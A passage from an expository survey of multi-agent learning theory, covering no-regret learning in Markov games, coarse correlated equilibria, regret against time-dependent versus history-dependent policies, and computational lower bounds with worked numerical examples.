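The convergence theorems also assume that every agent follows the learning rule, but an agent may gain by departing from it. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both earn nothing if their choices differ. If both choose A, agent 1 earns 2 and agent 2 earns 1. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed. Two satisficing learners could end up at either outcome. If agent 1 instead plays A in every phase, regardless of its test result, agent 2 stays dissatisfied until it also plays A almost all the time, and agent 1 gets its preferred outcome.

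## Learners without regret: the effect of allowing general deviations

The satisficing agents in the last section search for one equilibrium and then try to stay there. Many other learning methods aim only to keep each agent's regret low. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned with the best single policy chosen in hindsight, if the other agents had still followed the same policies. In one-shot games, simple methods can keep every agent's regret low, and this leads the agents to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). In games with several steps, the outcome depends on whether the single policy in this comparison can use the history.

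### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose some agents play a one-shot game T times, and a public random draw then picks one of these rounds for them to repeat. If agent i commits in advance to an action b instead, it gains on average

(1/T) Σ [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵗ)],

where aᵗ is the joint action in round t and a₋ᵢᵗ is the other agents' part of it. For the best b, this is the agent's regret divided by T. If every agent's regret is at most εT, no agent can gain more than ε by committing, so the random draw is a CCE to within ε. The converse also holds.

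Low regret is easy to achieve in a one-shot game. A standard method called Hedge gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far. With m actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret over T rounds is at most √(T ln m / 2), whatever the other agents do. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. Regret can be lower still when all agents use suitable methods. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026) give bounds for this case that do not grow with T.

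A game with several steps can be treated as a one-shot game in which each "action" is a complete policy for one episode. Take the first section's problem with two states, two actions and ten decisions, and suppose the total payoff of an episode lies between 0 and 1. The formula for Hedge then gives an average regret of 0.01 after about 69,000 episodes if the agent considers all deterministic time-dependent policies, and after 2.4 billion episodes if it considers all deterministic general ones. Computation is a greater obstacle, because Hedge keeps a weight for every policy. The agent would also have to know how each policy would have done against the other players.

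### What the history reveals

Suppose an opponent tosses a coin at the start of a ten-step episode and, depending on the result, plays 0 at every step or 1 at every step. A learner earns 1 at each step where its action matches the opponent's. Under a time-dependent policy, the learner's actions do not depend on the coin, so it earns 5 on average. A general policy can guess at the first step and copy the opponent's first action from then on, which earns 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 on average.

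The coin toss could also happen across episodes. An opponent that always plays 0 in 500 episodes and always plays 1 in another 500 uses only stationary policies. A learner who has earned 5,000 in total against this opponent has no regret against time-dependent policies but a regret of 4,500 against general policies. The learner would have a stationary best response to one fixed stationary policy, but when the opponent mixes such policies, its current policy is a hidden state that the learner needs memory to infer.

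A history-dependent policy can do better than every time-dependent one even when the learner does not see the opponent's actions. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) gives a two-step example in which the opponent picks an action at random and then repeats it. The learner's first payoff is 1/2 if the opponent plays 1 and 0 otherwise, whatever the learner does. Its second payoff is 1/2 if the two players' actions match and 0 otherwise. Every time-dependent policy earns 1/2 on average, while a policy that infers the opponent's action from the first payoff earns 3/4.

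Both comparisons hold the opponent's policies fixed, so they can miss losses caused by the opponent's reactions to the learner. Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous action. With the payoffs used earlier, a learner that defects for 100 rounds earns 5 + 99 = 104. It has no regret, because defecting is the best reply to the opponent's actual moves, but it would have earned 300 by always cooperating. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) shows that a learner can keep policy regret, which takes the opponent's reactions into account, to the order of √T in a wide class of large games.

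### Low regret against time-dependent policies

*Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) measures regret against time-dependent policies only. Even this regret can take impractically long to reduce against arbitrary opponents. According to earlier results summarised in the paper, a learner who does not know the transition probabilities may need more than 2ᴴ episodes of H steps before its average regret becomes small, which is over a billion episodes for 30 steps. The paper therefore assumes that all agents use the same algorithm, though they do not communicate.

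Let s stand for a combination of state and step, and let πₜ be the agent's policy in episode t. Its regret against an alternative policy π* is

Σₛ Σₜ qₜ(s) Σₐ [π*(a | s) − πₜ(a | s)] Qₜ(s, a).

Here qₜ(s) is the probability that the agent would have reached s in episode t by following π*, and Qₜ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and then following πₜ. The agent therefore faces a separate learning problem at each s, with weights qₜ(s) that it does not know.

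Changing how episodes are weighted can turn low regret into high regret. Suppose at some state, action A gives a reward of 1 in the first 500 episodes and 0 in the last 500, while action B does the reverse. A learner that always plays A has no regret if every episode counts equally, since always playing B would also have given a total of 500. But if the alternative policy would have reached this state only in the last 500 episodes, the learner's weighted regret is 500.

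The weights change only when the agents' policies change, so the algorithm makes the policies change slowly. At each state, an agent uses optimistic online mirror descent, which gradually shifts probability towards actions with higher values, using the latest values as a forecast of the next ones. When all agents' policies change slowly, the forecasts are accurate, which keeps later changes small. Erez and colleagues prove that the squared changes sum to at most the order of log T, so the changes themselves sum to at most roughly √T.

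Every action also keeps a minimum probability g. Apart from constants and logarithms, the changing weights add at most √T/g to the regret, and playing inferior actions adds at most gT. Setting g = T^(−1/4) makes these two terms equal and gives regret of order T^(3/4). For example, with T = 10,000 and g = 0.1, both terms are 1,000.

This rate holds if the agents learn the exact values Qₜ after each episode. If they estimate them instead, they hold their policies fixed for a block of episodes and average what they observe. Regret is then of order T^(8/9), provided that every state occurs with at least some minimum probability under every policy. To halve the average regret, agents need 16 times as many episodes with exact values and 512 times as many with estimates. The constants are also large. For two agents with two actions each, ten steps and 20 combinations of state and step, the T^(3/4)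 bound applies only after about 260 billion episodes.

The bounds cover swap regret, a stricter measure in which the alternative policy can replace each action in each state with another. The agents therefore approach a correlated equilibrium, provided that deviations cannot depend on the history.

Later papers disagree about the scope of this result. The 2022 paper states both rates for games in which all agents can affect the transitions, and Foster and colleagues describe it likewise. *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) also reports the T^(3/4) rate, but notes that it applies to a weaker kind of correlated equilibrium. However, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, cite a 2025 revision and write that the guarantee covers only games where agents affect each other's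 payoffs but not the transitions. They list fast independent learning with time-dependent policies as an open problem. The T^(3/4) rate is therefore uncertain for games where agents share control of the transitions. For the narrower class, where they affect only each other's payoffs, the 2022 paper gives a much better rate, of order log T.

### Three lower bounds

Foster and colleagues show that low regret against general policies is much harder to achieve, even if all agents use the same algorithm:

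| Number of agents | Policies the agents play | No algorithm can achieve low regret | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Time-dependent | in polynomial time | PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Three | General, if a computer can run them quickly | in polynomial time | PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one |
| m + 1 | General | without a number of queries exponential in m | None |

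The first two bounds hold even when the algorithm's designer knows the whole game. The third applies to games that the algorithm has to explore through queries, each of which returns the exact payoffs and transition probabilities for one state, step and joint action. If the algorithm can make only polynomially many queries per episode, the agents need exponentially many episodes to bring their average regret well below 1/m.

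This is possible because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With a fixed number of agents, an algorithm could query the whole game in polynomial time, so a bound for two or three agents requires a computational assumption. In one-shot games, the regret of standard methods does not depend on the number of agents.

These results also apply when a central computer controls every agent, as long as the agents choose their actions independently within each episode. They must do so if they have no shared source of random numbers.

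CCEs themselves remain easy to compute. In *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025), agents with full information approach one with an error of order (log T)/T. It is harder to find a CCE of the form that independent learners would produce.

### A short list that gives away a Nash equilibrium

If agents play T episodes with low regret, picking one episode uniformly at random and replaying the policies they used in it gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Foster and colleagues call this a sparse CCE. Whichever episode is picked, the agents act independently, and only the shared draw coordinates them.

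Matching pennies shows why such a list is hard to find. In a single round, a uniform draw from the four deterministic pairs of actions (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails) is a CCE, because both agents average 0 and neither can do better with a fixed action. But if the agents repeat the drawn pair for ten rounds, an agent that sees the opponent's first action can win all nine remaining rounds, so the same draw is no longer close to a CCE.

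To prove the bound for two agents, Foster and colleagues start with a one-shot game whose Nash equilibrium is hard to find, and have the agents play it many times in each episode. The states in their construction reveal the agents' earlier actions. The argument is simpler with one state and agents who see each other's actions directly. Each entry of the list then gives a pair of independent action distributions for every step.

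An agent who deviates knows the list but not which entry was drawn. It can start with equal weights on all entries and, after each step, multiply each entry's weight by the probability that entry gave to the opponent's action. For example, if one entry has the opponent play 0 with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, three 0s in a row make the first entry 27 times as likely as the second. The agent predicts the opponent's next action from the weighted average of the entries' probabilities and plays a best response to this prediction. This method is a version of Vovk's aggregating algorithm.

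With T entries and H steps, the average error in the predicted probabilities is at most √(ln T / (2H)). For a million entries and 10,000 steps, this is about 0.026. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the deviating agent then falls short of a true best response by at most 0.053 per step on average.

Suppose the list is a CCE in which no agent can gain more than 0.01 per step, even with a general policy. Then an agent's possible gain from a true best response, averaged over all entries and steps, is at most 0.063. The two agents' possible gains add up to at most 0.125 on average, so some entry has a step where the sum is at most 0.125 and neither agent can gain more than that. Since the agents act independently, their two distributions at that step are an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

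A computer can find this step by checking all 10 billion combinations of entry and step. An algorithm that quickly produced a short list with low regret would therefore find Nash equilibria quickly. The list would have to grow exponentially with the number of steps to stop the deviating agent from identifying the entry.

V-learning needs shared random numbers only after training. Foster and colleagues' first bound rules out low regret for its training policies, unless PPAD-hard problems are easy. Low regret would have let agents do without shared randomness altogether. V-learning's final plan is a CCE, but not a short list of independently played policies. By Foster and colleagues' count, the list could need up to K^(KHS+1) entries for K training episodes, H steps and S states. With 1,000 episodes, ten steps and two states, that number has about 60,000 digits.

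### Punishment, and a third agent who cannot be punished

The proof for two agents requires time-dependent policies, because an opponent with a general policy can notice a deviation and punish it. Deviating may then be unprofitable even if no step contains a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Foster and colleagues point out that when two agents repeat a one-shot game, a polynomial-time algorithm can find exact equilibria using such threats. They leave open whether sparse CCEs with general policies are hard to find in two-agent games.

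The three-agent construction uses an idea from work on the complexity of repeated games. A third agent, the "kibitzer" (a Yiddish word for an onlooker who gives advice), watches the other two play. At each step, the kibitzer picks one of them and recommends an action. That agent pays the kibitzer the amount it would have gained by following the advice. These transfers replace the payoffs of the original game.

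In matching pennies, for example, suppose both agents show heads and the second agent loses. If the kibitzer named the second agent and recommended tails, the kibitzer receives 2, because the agent would have won 1 instead of losing 1. If both agents toss fair coins, any advice earns the kibitzer 0 on average.

The other agents cannot punish the kibitzer. Whatever they do, at least one recommendation has an average payoff of 0 or more, so a kibitzer that can predict their play can avoid a loss. Each of the other agents can also avoid a loss by playing a best response, so the kibitzer gains almost nothing in a CCE. In a sparse CCE, however, the kibitzer could infer the first two agents' current policies from the history. If those policies were often far from a Nash equilibrium, it could gain by giving good advice, so the two agents must often play close to a Nash equilibrium.

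To find that equilibrium, an algorithm has to simulate episodes in which the kibitzer makes these inferences. The simulation is random, so the bound for three agents needs the stronger assumption about randomised algorithms.

### Ways around the lower bounds

Agents can avoid this difficulty if they share random numbers. They can train with V-learning for the first T^(2/3) episodes, then follow its final plan for the rest, using the shared numbers to coordinate. After K training episodes, the plan's error is of order 1/√K. With T = 1,000,000 and K = 10,000, training adds at most on the order of 10,000 to regret, and so does the remaining error of about 0.01 per episode. Regret is therefore of order T^(2/3), apart from factors that depend on the game. The same approach gives T^(3/4) with SPoCMAR. Foster and colleagues consider shared randomness too strong an assumption for a separate theory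 of low-regret learning, because it lets agents turn any method for computing a CCE into one for learning with low regret.

Comparing the learner with time-dependent policies also avoids the lower bounds, but this weaker guarantee can hold despite large losses. In the coin example, a learner could meet it with 5 when 9.5 was possible. Foster and colleagues do not think there is a definitive answer about which comparison is right, though they note that experiments with several learning agents often use policies with memory.

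One intermediate comparison adds the last joint action to the state. Copying the opponent's last action then becomes a time-dependent policy, so a guarantee for the enlarged game would cover it. The number of states can grow quickly as more joint actions are recorded. For two agents with two actions each, recording the last five joint actions multiplies it by up to 1,024.

Erez and colleagues report that in two-agent zero-sum games, earlier methods bring the agents' current policies close to a Nash equilibrium, with regret of order √T if the agents know the exact values. Inferring an opponent's policy then helps an agent little, because no reply to that policy gains much. This approach excludes games in which the agents have some interests in common.

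Farina and colleagues show that independent learning is efficient when one agent controls every transition, but they measure regret against stationary policies. A one-state game trivially has a single controller, so single control alone does not stop an agent from inferring the others' policies from the history.

### Accepting a much longer list

Yorulmaz and colleagues keep general deviations and independent agents, and instead allow the number of episodes to grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. Their algorithm is also a form of optimistic mirror descent, but it learns at a different speed for each step.

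For general deviations, the regret formula weights histories instead of states. The weight of a history at step h depends on the agents' policies at earlier steps. The algorithm therefore changes its rules for early steps very slowly, which keeps the weights steady while the rules for later steps adjust. Its learning rate at step h is proportional to T^(−α), with α = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1). With ten steps and a million episodes, the learning rate at each step is about 3.8 times the rate at the step before, so the rate at the last step is about 170,000 times the rate at the first.

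The average regret over T episodes of H steps falls as T^(−3/(3H+1)). With ten steps, halving it takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. For two agents with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1 per step, the theorem guarantees only after more than 10⁴⁵ episodes that no agent can gain more than 1 per episode by deviating, when the most an agent can earn in an episode is 10.

With a list this long, it may be impossible to tell which entry the agents are using. Ten observations of a binary action can produce only 1,024 different sequences, far too few to distinguish so many entries.

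Learning may be much faster in practice than the guarantee suggests. Yorulmaz and colleagues tested the algorithm on four small games, including a routing game and a public-goods game with three agents. The possible gain from a general deviation fell in all four games, in runs of 1,000 episodes with exact values and 500,000 with estimated values. Every state had a probability of at least 0.05 of occurring, whatever time-dependent policies the agents used, which made the values easier to estimate.

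With discounting, the algorithm can ignore distant steps, as in backward induction. To keep the error in the discounted total below 0.1, it must consider 51 steps at γ = 0.9 but only six at γ = 0.5. For a fixed discount factor, the number of episodes is then quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so the exponent grows only logarithmically.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove a hardness result, assuming that the standard PPAD-complete problem takes exponential time. Under this assumption, for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a list of polynomial length whose error shrinks as a certain power of the game's size. The proof adapts Foster and colleagues' construction to episodes whose length grows only logarithmically with the size of the one-shot game. Because the episodes are so short, discounting shrinks later payoffs only polynomially,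 and a small enough error still reveals a Nash equilibrium.

The exact complexity between these two bounds is still unknown. Yorulmaz and colleagues also ask whether agents could learn in polynomial time with some form of shared information weaker than common random numbers.
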